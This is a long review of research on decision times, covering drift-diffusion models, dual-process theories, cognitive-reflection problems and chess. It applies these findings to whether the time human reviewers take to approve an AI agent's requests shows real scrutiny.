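A drift-diffusion model with a neutral starting point cannot produce this pattern. Time pressure narrows the bounds, so noise affects choices more and everyone's choices should move towards 50%. Chen and Krajbich argue that people start closer to the bound for the kind of option they usually prefer. When the bounds are narrow, this head start is a larger share of the distance to that bound.

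In an invented example, a person weakly prefers the generous option (a drift rate of 0.1 towards it), and time pressure reduces the distance from the neutral starting point to each bound from 2 to 1. If she starts at the neutral point, she would choose generously 60% of the time without pressure and 55% with it. If she starts 0.5 units closer to the generous bound, she would do so 71% of the time without pressure and 79% with it. This head start matters less when her preference is strong. At a drift rate of 0.5, time pressure would lower her share of generous choices from 94% to 90% even with the same head start.

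To check the explanation, Chen and Krajbich estimated starting points from the games without time limits. On a scale from 0 (the generous bound) to 1 (the selfish bound), the starting point was 0.40 for the people who were more generous under pressure than under delay and 0.55 for the rest. This difference is good evidence for the explanation because the starting points came from a separate set of choices, not the ones being explained. Allowing a biased start also improved the fit for 71 of the 102 people, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

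Even with a 2-second limit, people took longer when they valued the two options more similarly. If they had switched to an automatic response that ignored the details, this relationship should have weakened greatly or disappeared. Apparent intuition under time pressure may therefore be an ordinary weighing of the options that ends early, while the person's initial inclination still has a large influence. A growing queue would have the same effect on a reviewer already inclined to approve, and she would approve more of the doubtful requests.

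Difficulty can also distort experiments on time pressure. *Is fairness intuitive?* (Merkel and Lohse, 2016) distinguishes easy choices from intuitive ones. Fair choices could be slow because they are hard in a particular game, even if relying on intuition would make people choose fairly more often. The drift-diffusion model predicts that hurrying people can raise or lower the share of fair choices, depending on whether those who prefer the fair option find the choice easier or harder than those who prefer the selfish one. A rise is therefore clear evidence for fair intuitions only in games where the model predicts a fall, and the absence of a rise is clear evidence against them only where the model predicts a rise.

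Merkel and Lohse varied the benefits of fairness to create two kinds of games. Time pressure did not increase fair choices in either. They acknowledge that a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand found more cooperation, on average, when experimenters promoted intuition, so whether people are cooperative by nature remains an open question. But an experimenter who sets the time limits at least knows why some people answered faster than others, while a researcher who lets people choose their own times has to find out why.

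### The dual-process reply

Pennycook and colleagues agree that it is a mistake to call an answer intuitive or deliberate because of its speed. Dual-process researchers call this the labelling fallacy, and several had warned against it before 2015. But Pennycook and colleagues object that Krajbich and colleagues criticise one class of dual-process theory without mentioning others, many of which do not label responses by their speed.

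One important group of theories treats conflict as a cause of deliberation. Most of the evidence comes from base-rate problems. Such a problem might state that 99.5% of a group are nurses and then describe a member, Paul, who fits the stereotype of a doctor, so that the base rate and the stereotype favour different answers. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic (2008), 81% of answers followed the stereotype. But people who gave the stereotypical answer took about five seconds longer when the base rate contradicted it than when the two agreed.

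That experiment compared problems with and without a conflict, so it does not depend on calling either answer intuitive. People took longer on the problems with a conflict, whichever answer they gave. Other researchers found the same sensitivity to conflict with syllogisms and several other kinds of problem, and in measures such as memory, confidence and skin conductance.

Pennycook and colleagues explain the delay with a three-stage model. The problem first triggers one or more intuitive answers. The person may then notice a conflict between them, which prompts deliberate thought. If so, the extra five seconds do include deliberation, which seems to restore some of decision time's value as a sign of it.

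Even when a long decision time reflects deliberation, it gives an auditor too little assurance. The participants who noticed something wrong and thought for longer still gave the answer that the base rate made very unlikely. A reviewer might likewise sense that a request is odd, deliberate for another five seconds and talk herself into approving it without scrutinizing it.

A sequential-sampling model can also explain why conflict slows people, since evidence on both sides lowers the drift rate. Pennycook and colleagues therefore offer a second finding that they think a simple model of this kind cannot easily explain. Conflict clearly slowed stereotypical answers when the base rate was extreme (995 lawyers and 5 engineers), and slowed them less when it was moderate (700 and 300). But answers that followed the base rate took equally long in both cases. If a more extreme base rate only made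 the two answers more closely matched, it should have affected both kinds of answer.

In the three-stage model, everyone who follows the base rate has to override the stereotype, which takes the same time at every base rate because the stereotypes are the same. Among people who follow the stereotype, some notice the conflict and think about it, while others never notice it and answer quickly. A moderate base rate is easier to overlook, so more of them answer quickly and their average time is lower.

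This seems to give the dual-process account a real but limited advantage, because a sequential-sampling model with enough additional parameters could also fit the pattern. Sequential-sampling models also predict well how much longer a person will take as two options become closer in value, which the dual-process account does not by itself predict. The two camps agree that conflict lengthens decisions, and mainly disagree about whether the extra time comes from one process running longer or from a second process starting.

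Wim De Neys, a dual-process theorist and the first author of the base-rate experiment, reviewed research on reasoning, moral judgement and cooperation in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022). He found no solid ground for assuming that fast, intuitive thinking cannot produce certain responses. A fast approval may therefore be a good one if the expert can intuit the right answer.

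### Two processes in one model

Hybrid models combine elements of both accounts. In *Errors, Fast and Slow* (2024), Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani assume that each decision comes from either an intuitive or a deliberative process, with some probability of each. Both processes are noisy, but the intuitive one is faster and more consistent. One can build such a model from two drift-diffusion processes with the same bounds, giving the intuitive one the higher drift rate towards the answer it favours.

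The predictions depend on whether the two processes usually lead to the same answer. In the Stroop task, the standard example, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Reading the word is the intuitive process, which helps when "red" appears in red ink (alignment) and misleads when "blue" appears in red ink (conflict).

As an invented example, suppose each process makes half of the decisions. The intuitive process takes 1 second and gives its favoured answer 90% of the time. The deliberative process takes 3 seconds and is right 80% of the time.

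| Type of case | Share of answers wrong | Mean time of wrong answers | Mean time of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 55% | 1.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Alignment | 15% | 2.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

When the intuitive and deliberative processes conflict, wrong answers are faster than right ones because most of them come from the intuitive process. When the two processes align, wrong answers are slower than right ones because the intuitive process rarely produces them and most come from deliberation. The same person, using the same two processes, can therefore make fast errors on one kind of case and slow errors on another.

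Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested these predictions on data that other researchers had collected for different purposes. The data came from 31 experiments, including Stroop tasks, memory tests and economic decisions, and strongly supported the predictions. Versions of the drift-diffusion model that let the drift rate and the starting point vary between trials can fit either fast or slow errors, but they do not predict which will occur. The hybrid model does, if the researcher can identify the two processes in advance. It is not designed to reproduce the full distribution of decision times, so it does not replace the drift-diffusion model for that purpose.

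For approvals, this is the strongest argument that a long time indicates scrutiny. A harmful request that looks routine is a conflict case. In the example, a deliberative verdict on it would be right 80% of the time and an intuitive one only 10%, so a longer time would be strong evidence in the reviewer's favour. On a harmless request that looks harmless, the intuitive verdict would be right slightly more often than the deliberative one. But the auditor would have to know which requests were harmful and looked routine, and a log of durations doesn't include that information. The deliberating reviewer also needs to see the evidence of harm, which was missing from the prompt for the malicious build described earlier.

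### Questions that take half a minute

Most of these experiments involve choices that take a few seconds, much less time than many reviews. A response that takes half a minute or more almost always includes some deliberation. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) studied response times on this scale in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*. They paid 158 students in Cologne for correct answers to reasoning problems and set no time limit.

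Most of the problems came in pairs. One version had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a postcard and a pen cost 110 cents together, and the postcard costs 100 cents more than the pen. How much is the pen? Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. The other version removed the conflict between the tempting answer and the correct one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues matched the two texts closely in length, so reading times should differ little.

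| Problem | Tempting version: median time | Tempting version: errors | Other version: median time | Other version: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a pen | 29.1 s | 42% | 17.3 s | 0% |
| Machines making tyres | 21.6 s | 28% | 37.2 s | 22% |
| Profit on a pig | 33.7 s | 44% | 28.9 s | 27% |
| Loss on shares | 36.0 s | 18% | 33.2 s | 6% |
| Taxi and witness | 43.7 s | 62% | 38.7 s | 27% |
| Camera that detects criminals | 30.6 s | 40% | 34.8 s | 6% |
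| Test for a rare disorder | 32.3 s | 85% | 31.6 s | 4% |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derived their predictions by dividing response time into two parts, the time to detect and resolve a conflict and the time taken by whichever process then produces the answer. If a problem is changed so that the intuitive answer is correct, there is less conflict to resolve and more people can use the fast process, so they should answer faster. Removing the intuitive answer means that everyone has to calculate, which should slow them down. The tyre problem was changed in this second way. In the tempting version, 5 machines make 5 tyres in 5 minutes, and many people say that 100 machines would need 100 minutes to make 100 tyres. In the other version, the numbers were chosen so that no intuitive answer comes to mind. People took 72% longer over it, with no statistically reliable improvement in accuracy.

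The first four problems fit the predictions, but the last three, which test whether people neglect base rates, do not as a group. The taxi problem behaves as expected, but people took longer on the easier version of the camera problem. The two versions of the medical problem took about equally long, although 85% of people got one wrong and only 4% got the other wrong. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues pooled these three problems and adjusted for the length of the text, the easier versions took longer overall. That contradicts both the dual-process prediction and the general rule that easier decisions are faster.

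The medical problem suggests a reason. The test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in only 1% of healthy people, but the disorder affects just one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people put that chance above 50%. The question may not have felt hard to them, because the evidence as they understood it pointed firmly to the wrong answer. In the drift-diffusion model, this corresponds to a strongly negative drift rate, which produces quick, wrong decisions. An expert's rating of a request's difficulty may therefore fail to predict how long reviewers take, if the reviewers misread the evidence in the same direction.

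On the pen, tyre and similar problems, people who gave the tempting wrong answer took about 18% longer than people who gave the right one, in a regression that controlled for personality, numeracy and general speed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn that this compares different people, and that those who answered wrongly may be slower thinkers. An auditor who compares different reviewers' decision times faces the same problem.

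### Telling people to deliberate

A more direct way to study deliberation is to instruct people to deliberate. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two shares, based on good or bad forecasts from four experts. The screen showed how often each expert had been right. About half of the participants were told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the others were told to reflect and take their time.

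The deliberate group took an average of 9.2 seconds per choice and the intuitive group 5.6. The deliberate group chose the better share, as calculated from the experts' records, 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the intuitive group. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups and everyone faced the same 60 problems, the extra time reflected the instruction to deliberate. But decision time did not reliably show which group a person was in. Given the reported effect size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the deliberate group would be slower only about 73% of the time.

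Forst and Glöckner then asked whether the two groups had reached their decisions in different ways. They compared a network model called Parallel Constraint Satisfaction with several simple rules, including following the best expert who had a preference, counting favourable forecasts, and adding up forecasts weighted by reliability. In the network model, each expert and each share is a node, and activation passes back and forth between the nodes until the network settles on one share. The network takes longer to settle when forecasts conflict.

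The network model best fit the choices, times and confidence ratings of 59% of people, and the mix of strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. Both groups took longer when the forecasts conflicted, even though the number of forecasts was always the same, and this relationship was stronger in the deliberate group. Asking people to deliberate therefore did not stop difficulty from influencing their times, and if anything increased its influence.

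The result does not prove that intuition and deliberation are the same process. Forst and Glöckner did not include a drift-diffusion model in the comparison, and they accept that other tasks, or stronger ways of inducing deliberation, might engage different processes. Greater caution could explain why the deliberate group took longer and chose better, but Forst and Glöckner doubt that it explains everything, because that group was no more confident.

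*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, by Glöckner and Jekel (2026), used the same kind of task to compare 249 people who differed in how reflective they were, over 61,604 choices. Those who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers chose better (a correlation of 0.32) but were no slower (−0.03). *Intuition in decision making*, which used the drift-diffusion model to study risky choices, also found that people with high scores on such a test performed better, and that they relied more on intuition. More reflective people evidently do not always take longer to decide.

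In Glöckner and Jekel's data, people who took longer on average chose better, with a correlation of 0.40. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that time can be informative. The conditions were favourable, because each person's average covered about 250 randomly generated problems of one type, so differences in difficulty largely cancelled out. Even then, average time accounted for only about 16% of the variation in accuracy between people. A reviewer's average time over a few dozen dissimilar requests would be a poorer guide to accuracy.

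Extra time also helps some people more than others. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, found that deliberate thinking benefits from combining slower processing with knowledge suited to the problem. A reviewer who does not know that a command overwrites a shared file will gain little from looking at the command for another minute.

In the share-picking experiments, all the forecasts were on the screen from the start, so participants only had to combine them. A reviewer can also spend a minute gathering new information by opening a file, running a test or asking a colleague. Forst and Glöckner's findings do not cover this kind of search.

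## How the rule for stopping links time to accuracy

Forst and Glöckner told half of their participants to take their time, but all participants chose for themselves when to stop, as do most people who review an agent's requests. More time improves decisions when something external, such as a deadline, sets the stopping point, but if people stop once they feel ready, the decisions that take them longest can be their least accurate.

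### Imposed and chosen stopping times

Suppose an approval screen closes after a fixed time T and records whichever verdict the evidence favours at that moment. In the drift-diffusion model, the net evidence at time T has a mean of vT and a standard deviation of s√T. The chance that it lies on the right side of zero is therefore

accuracy at a fixed time T = Φ(v√T/s)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. On the hard case from the earlier example (v = 0.5, s = 1), the verdict would be right 69% of the time after 1 unit, 84% after 4 units and 93% after 9. Strzalecki (2023), in *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, calls this the informational effect: more time brings more information, which leads to better decisions. The stopping time can even be random, as long as it has nothing to do with the evidence.

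A reviewer who chooses when to stop does so when the evidence reaches one of her bounds. The cautious reviewer in the earlier example (b = 2) takes 3.05 units on average over the same hard case and is right 88% of the time. If the screen always closed after 3.05 units, she would be right only 81% of the time, and she would need 5.6 units to get back to 88%. Choosing is more efficient because she stops early when the evidence is clear and takes longer when it is mixed. But it also means her quick decisions are no longer the ones based on the least evidence.

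A company might find that reviewers make fewer mistakes when it sets a deadline of 60 seconds per request instead of 10. It could not conclude that the 60-second approvals in its log are better than the 10-second ones, because the reviewers chose how long to spend on each logged request.

The two kinds of stopping can also mix. Fudenberg and colleagues cite reports that people's slower decisions are usually less accurate, but are more accurate when the experimenter rewards speed. They suggest that people under time pressure may stop more or less at random, which would restore the informational effect. A reviewer whose colleagues keep interrupting her might show the same pattern, because the interruptions are unrelated to the evidence on her screen.

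### Bounds that widen, stay constant or narrow

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) prove how accuracy changes with a chosen decision time in a single case. The bounds lie at a distance b(t) on either side of the starting point, and b(t) may change over time. Accuracy rises with decision time if the bounds widen, stays level if they are constant, and falls if they narrow.

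The proof rests on a short calculation. If a reviewer stops at time t, her net evidence must be either b(t), which gives the right answer, or −b(t), which gives the wrong one. Net evidence at time t follows a normal distribution with mean vt and variance s²t. Dividing its density at b(t) by its density at −b(t) gives

odds of being right, given a decision at time t = exp(2v·b(t)/s²)

The time t cancels except where it affects the bound. The condition that the reviewer has not reached a bound earlier also cancels, because it affects both sides equally. The net evidence she had when she stopped is what matters, and with constant bounds this is always b, whether she took ten seconds or ten minutes to collect it.

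In the hard case, with bounds fixed at 2, the cautious reviewer is right 88% of the time, however long she takes to decide. If her bounds start at 2 and narrow as she grows impatient, she is right 88% of the time when she decides at the start, 73% when the bounds have narrowed to 1, and 62% when they have narrowed to 0.5. Her slow decisions are then less accurate than her quick ones on the same case.

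Whether a reviewer's bounds narrow or widen depends partly on how much she loses by taking longer. A reviewer with a growing queue has a reason to narrow her bounds, while one whose queue has just emptied might widen them. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that practically any pattern of bounds is optimal for some pattern of losses from delay. So even if we know that a reviewer uses her time sensibly, we can't tell from that alone whether her slower decisions are more accurate.

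### Why a long stalemate is a reason to stop

Even if each extra second of delay is equally bad, a person may do best to narrow the bounds over time, depending on what she knows at the start. Suppose she knows how much better one option is than the other, but not which is better. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, she can only attribute that to noise. She has as much to gain from further thought as she did at the start, so her bounds should stay constant.

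Now suppose she doesn't know how far apart the options are. After a long time, balanced evidence suggests that they are nearly equal, in which case choosing the wrong one would cost her little. She should stop and pick either. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the best bounds for such a person eventually shrink to zero, and that a good approximation is

b(t) ≈ 1/(g + ht)

The constants g and h are both larger when she loses more by waiting, and g is also larger when she was already fairly sure how the options compare. Once t is large, doubling the time spent roughly halves the net evidence she should require. In data from a choice experiment, these bounds described more of the participants than either constant bounds or exponentially falling bounds did.

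The exact optimal bounds do not have to fall at every moment, so accuracy may not fall steadily when the same choice is repeated. Across many different decisions, however, accuracy does decline with decision time if the person's expectations about the options are correct on average.

This reasoning suits a choice between two lunches better than an approval. If two lunches still seem equally good after a minute, it hardly matters which one a person orders. But if a reviewer still can't tell after a minute whether a script will delete customer records, her decision matters a great deal. She can infer from a long stalemate that the case is hard, but not how much harm a mistake would do. It might still be sensible for her to lower her bounds, since more time on a hard case may teach her little, but the accuracy she gives up could be valuable.

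### Easy and hard cases in one log

As in Ratcliff and McKoon's pooled example, slow answers can be less accurate even if the bounds never move, because more of them come from hard cases. The model also gives the mix of cases at each decision time. With s = 1, a constant bound b, and drift rates of v₁ for easy cases and v₂ for hard ones,

likelihood of time t if hard / likelihood of time t if easy = [cosh(v₂b)/cosh(v₁b)] · exp((v₁² − v₂²)t/2)

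The ratio grows exponentially with time. For the less cautious reviewer in the earlier example (b = 1, with drift rates of 4 and 0.5), and equal numbers of easy and hard cases, it gives these results:

| Decision time | Share of these decisions that are hard cases | Accuracy of these decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 82% |
| 1 | 99% | 73% |

Her caution is the same in every row, and so is her accuracy on each kind of case. Only the mix of cases changes.

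Fudenberg and colleagues describe this as one of two selection effects that work against the benefit of having more information. The other occurs within a single case, when the evidence happens to be clear early and the person stops. In their model, the two effects together always outweigh that benefit.

The result holds for one person facing one kind of decision. People usually take longer to choose between apartments than between lunches, even if the difference in value is the same, because at the outset the apartments could have differed by much more. The result can also fail across people, because someone who gives up much less than a colleague by spending time on a decision will take longer and be right more often.

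An approval log usually contains approvals by several reviewers, so it can show both patterns at once. Each reviewer's slowest approvals may be her worst, even if the reviewer who is slowest on average is the best. So Glöckner and Jekel's finding that slower people chose better does not imply that any one person chose better when they took longer.

### Giving up on very hard cases

So far, the reviewer has applied the same bounds to easy and hard cases. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, asks what happens if she can see how hard a case is and adjusts her caution to the value of further thought. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong answer is worth 0, and each unit of time costs c. She wants to choose the b that maximises her accuracy minus c times her mean decision time. Widening the bounds a little makes her more accurate but also slower. At the best b the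 two effects balance, which (with s = 1) happens when

sinh(2vb) + 2vb = v²/c

The table below gives the solutions for c = 0.1. The last column shows how long the same cases would take if she kept the caution that is best for v = 1.

| Drift rate v | Best caution b | Mean decision time | Accuracy | Mean time if b stayed at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 99% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 94% | 1.17 |
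| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 75% | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 58% | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 51% | 1.79 |

Accuracy falls steadily as cases get harder, but decision time rises and then falls. It peaks at about 1.36 units, at a drift rate of about 0.7. On the hardest case in the table, the reviewer decides almost immediately and is right only slightly more often than chance.

She has good reason to be less cautious on the case with a drift rate of 0.25. If she kept her caution at 1.34, she would be right 66% of the time instead of 58%, but would take 1.74 units of time to decide. After subtracting the penalty for her time, she would be left with 0.49, less than the 0.50 she could expect from guessing immediately.

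In the middle of the table, cases with drift rates of 1 and 0.5 take almost the same time, although she is right 94% of the time at the first rate and 75% at the second. A decision that takes about half a unit might be an easy case that she nearly always gets right or a very hard one on which she is close to guessing.

How hard a case must be before she gives up depends on the stakes. If mistakes mattered ten times as much to her relative to her time (c = 0.01), she would spend 13.4 units of time instead of 0.38 on the case with a drift rate of 0.25, and would be right 89% of the time. The stakes in the model are the reviewer's own, so an employee who would lose little if a bad script ran may be sensible, from her point of view, to give up on cases that her employer would want her to study for an hour.

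When a reviewer gives up, she falls back on what she believed at the start. If she expects most requests to be harmless, she usually approves, as the reviewer with a strong prior did in the earlier example. But if a wrong approval would be far worse for her than a wrong refusal, she may refuse instead.

Gonçalves shows that the rise and fall of decision time with difficulty does not depend on the details of this model. Under fairly general assumptions about the cost of information, expected time cannot keep rising as problems get harder, although a single peak requires further conditions. He also cites experiments by Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer in which faster choices were better in simple situations and worse in complicated ones.

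The most important assumption is whether people can recognise difficulty in advance. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that they can't. In the 2026 version of *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves shows that decision time increases with difficulty when people do not adjust to it, as in the last column of the table, but rises and then falls when they see the difficulty beforehand and adjust optimally.

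Approvals probably include both situations. A reviewer can see at a glance that a change to 2,000 lines of unfamiliar code will be hard to check, and may approve it without checking carefully. The malicious build that Zhong and colleagues describe looks like a routine command, so nothing would prompt her to adjust her caution.

### Able and less able reviewers

Students who hand in an exam early have often done either very well or very badly. Gonçalves uses this observation to introduce a similar result about ability. In his model, people can work harder to get better evidence per unit of time, and effort is less burdensome for more able people. A more able person therefore puts in more effort for the same burden per unit of time, which gives her a higher drift rate on every case.

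Suppose an able reviewer has twice her colleague's drift rate on each case. According to the table above, if his drift rate is 1 and hers is 2, she takes 0.52 units of time and he takes 1.17. If his is 0.25 and hers is 0.5, she takes 1.15 units and he takes 0.38, because he has given up and she hasn't. If his is 0.5 and hers is 1, they take almost the same time, but he is right in 75% of cases and she is right in 94%.

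The able reviewer is more accurate on all cases, but faster on easy ones and slower on very hard ones. A manager who treated either fast or slow decisions as a sign of accuracy would rank the two reviewers wrongly on some cases. Averaging decision times over all cases would not help much, since the result would depend on how many hard cases were in the queue.

Some evidence from testing fits this prediction. Gonçalves cites several psychological studies in which faster answers go with higher ability on simple tasks and with lower ability on complex ones. *Intelligence and thinking speed* (Dolan, 2023) describes research in which people with higher fluid intelligence, a measure of problem-solving ability, took longer over difficult tasks. The less able may have been quicker because they gave up early, were less cautious on every task, or failed to notice what made the difficult tasks difficult.

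### Measuring difficulty with a small bonus

If decision time does not reliably show which problems are hard, analysts need another measure. When the right answers are known, they can use the share of mistakes. Gonçalves proposes a test for when nobody knows the right answers. The analyst picks one option in each of two problems, pays people a small bonus for choosing it, and observes how much more often they choose it. The problem in which choices shift more is the harder one.

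The bonus works because people are less sure of their answers on hard problems. Someone who is 99% sure that an option is wrong will not choose it for an extra cent, but someone who is 51% sure might. In the worked example, two options are equally likely to be right, and choosing one of them earns a bonus worth 1% of the payoff for a right answer. Without the bonus, people choose that option half the time. Gonçalves's equations imply that the bonus raises this share by about 0.1 percentage points when the drift rate is 1, 0.7 points when it is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.25, and 20 points when it is 0.1. The effect always grows as problems get harder, whereas decision time can rise or fall.

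The test can compare problems across a population with different preferences, as long as the mix of people is the same for both problems. But according to the abstract of the 2026 version, choices are more sensitive to subsidies both in harder problems and among less able people. An analyst who wants to measure difficulty must therefore hold ability constant, and vice versa.

A company would have trouble running this test on live approvals. It would have to pay reviewers for approving or refusing requests whether or not that was the right decision, and it would need a very large number of requests to detect an effect of a fraction of a percentage point. The test is more practical for comparing two designs of an approval screen in a trial with harmless requests. It would show which design makes the decision harder, but a low difficulty score would not show that reviewers had scrutinised anything.

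### Evidence from chess

Professional chess players take longer over their decisions than participants in most experiments, and they have more at stake. A clock times each move exactly, and computer programs that play far better than any human can grade it. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 games between professionals. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often make from memory. They counted a move as good if a leading chess program ranked it best.

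In classical chess, where each player has at least two hours, each additional minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move. The comparison is between moves by the same player in the same game, so the result can't be explained by slow players being weaker.

Sunde and colleagues then adjusted for the time left on the clock and for two measures of difficulty: how much computation the program needed to analyse the position, and how far the best move stood out from the second best. The gap shrank only to 1.8 points per minute. It was 11 points per minute in rapid chess, where players typically have about 15 minutes for the game, and 55 in blitz, where they typically have about three minutes, so a minute is a large part of the total. When Sunde and colleagues sorted the moves of each format into ten groups from fastest to slowest, quality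 declined steadily and by similar amounts in all three formats, so a few very fast, obvious moves can't explain the result.

Players' accuracy fell more steeply with longer thought when they were short of time, when the position was complex and when the best move was hard to tell from the next best. Long thought was least likely to lead to the best move in the last two cases, even though they seemed to need it most.

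The chess data clearly support the claim that when people choose how long to think, their slower decisions can be worse, even if they are experts who think for minutes. The data are less helpful in showing why. Sunde and colleagues write that standard drift-diffusion models predict better choices after longer thought once difficulty is held constant. The theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues implies that accuracy should stay level if the bounds are constant. If the adjustments captured difficulty completely, the chess data fit neither prediction. Narrowing bounds would explain the decline, since a player who is unsure how much better one move is than another has reason to accept weaker evidence as the minutes pass.

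But the adjustments probably did not fully account for difficulty, because a position that is simple for a computer can confuse a person. Sunde and colleagues tried several other measures, including some from a program trained to imitate human players, and the decline remained about as large. They conclude that longer times reflect difficulty as the player perceives it, which none of the measures fully captures. If so, mixing easier and harder positions could produce the whole decline even with constant bounds. Adjusting approval times for difficulty would likely work even less well, because few requests come with measures of difficulty as good as those for chess.

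The data show no sign of the quick decisions that Gonçalves's theory predicts for the very hardest positions. By every measure that Sunde and colleagues tried, players took longer over more complex positions. The researchers point out that the prediction is hard to test without knowing how difficult a position seems to the player. Professionals playing for prize money may also rarely consider a position not worth the effort. A reviewer facing her fortieth request of the day, with little of her own at stake, seems more likely to give up.

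Having less time to think can still make players' moves worse. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared imposed and chosen times, using the games of twenty grandmasters who had played in both a standard tournament, with an average of 3 minutes per move, and a blitz tournament, with 7.5 seconds. They used a chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position compared with the best move, in units equal to the value of a pawn. Forcing the players to decide faster almost doubled the average loss per move, from 0.20 in the standard games to 0.38 in the blitz games.

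Vidulich and Tsang studied move times that players chose themselves in 11 world championship matches among seven champions. Slow moves generally lost more than fast ones, which took less than a minute. The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline for each player to complete 40 moves, when losses on fast moves rose sharply. Fast moves also lost more when the player had five minutes or less until the deadline than when there was more time. A fast move was therefore usually a good sign unless the clock had forced it.

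They also describe a laboratory experiment by Moxley and colleagues, who asked players to think aloud about a position for up to five minutes. The moves they finally chose were better than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. Stronger players kept their first idea in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. So thinking longer about a given position helped, even though players most often go wrong in the positions they think about longest.

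In the championship games, players made the fewest mistakes on fast moves, but those mistakes were large, typically equivalent to losing more than a pawn. The longer players thought, the more often they erred and the smaller their errors were. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra time may have prevented worse mistakes in difficult positions. If approvals follow the same pattern, a company that counts mistakes will find most of them among the slow approvals, but the few among the quick ones may do more damage.

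## What an approval log records besides weighing the case

An approval log keeps timing even when the reviewer is away from her desk, whereas a chess clock usually times a player who is at the board. Non-decision time, which lasts a fraction of a second in a laboratory, can therefore make up most of the time the log records in an office.

### The parts of the interval

A reviewer first has to notice the request. She then reads it, works out what the agent did earlier that led to it, weighs whether to allow it, and clicks to submit her decision. She may also stop at any point to answer a colleague. Software could record events that help divide the time between the request and the click into these activities, but each event would leave some uncertainty about what she was doing.

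| Part of the interval | Events that could mark it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before she notices | A notification appears; the approval window gains focus | Whether she was looking at the screen |
| Reading | She scrolls or expands the command | Whether she took in the text; a short request needs no scrolling |
| Reconstructing what the agent did | She opens a file or an earlier step, or runs a test | Whether that file or test had any bearing on the danger |
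| Weighing | None | Everything |
| Interruption or idling | The window loses focus; typing and scrolling stop | Whether she was away, thinking, or reading a file in another program |
| Clicking | The pointer moves to the button | Whether she had decided long before |

An auditor may be able to subtract waiting and obvious interruptions from the logged time. Time spent reading, reconstructing and weighing the case is harder to separate, because a reviewer gathers evidence as she reads and may lean towards a verdict before she finishes.

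Dividing decision time even roughly into searching and choosing can change a comparison. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), people chose between options shown either through an augmented-reality "X-ray" display or on a flat map. They took longer with the X-ray display. The researchers then subtracted the time each person needed to find at least two options, because nobody can choose before then. When people had no AI advice, the remaining times did not differ significantly between the displays, which suggests that much of the extra time went on searching.

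In code review, it is hard to tell when a review begins. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at one software company. It separated the wait for a reviewer from the review itself, which it timed from the first review or comment by a person other than the author. It had to exclude bots, which produced about 38% of the review records. But when a reviewer reads a change and approves it without commenting first, the approval is the first recorded event, so the reading time counts as waiting. Such cases became more common as AI wrote more of the code. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

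Reviewers can also scrutinize work before the decision timer starts. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers begin overseeing a coding agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue through repeated verification. A reviewer who corrected the agent's plan and watched it carry out each step may need only two seconds to approve the last one.

### Eyes on the screen

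Scrolling and window focus show at most that the text was in front of the reviewer. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a study in which people supervised agents that operate websites. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed quickly. A log would have recorded an open, active window even while they were missing those actions.

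Eye tracking is more precise than any event an approval screen could record. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used it in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* to study 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked longer at the same passage when it carried the label. The label added about 5 seconds on a 6-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. It made little difference on the shortest passages.

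Many participants said that they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues found no change in the length of their eye jumps, which are usually shorter when people read closely. The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they had used it in their review, so some of the extra time may have been spent comparing the code with the prompt, which could be useful checking. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether anyone found them, so the experiment shows that a label can lengthen a review, but not whether the longer review was better.

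### Four ways to show a request

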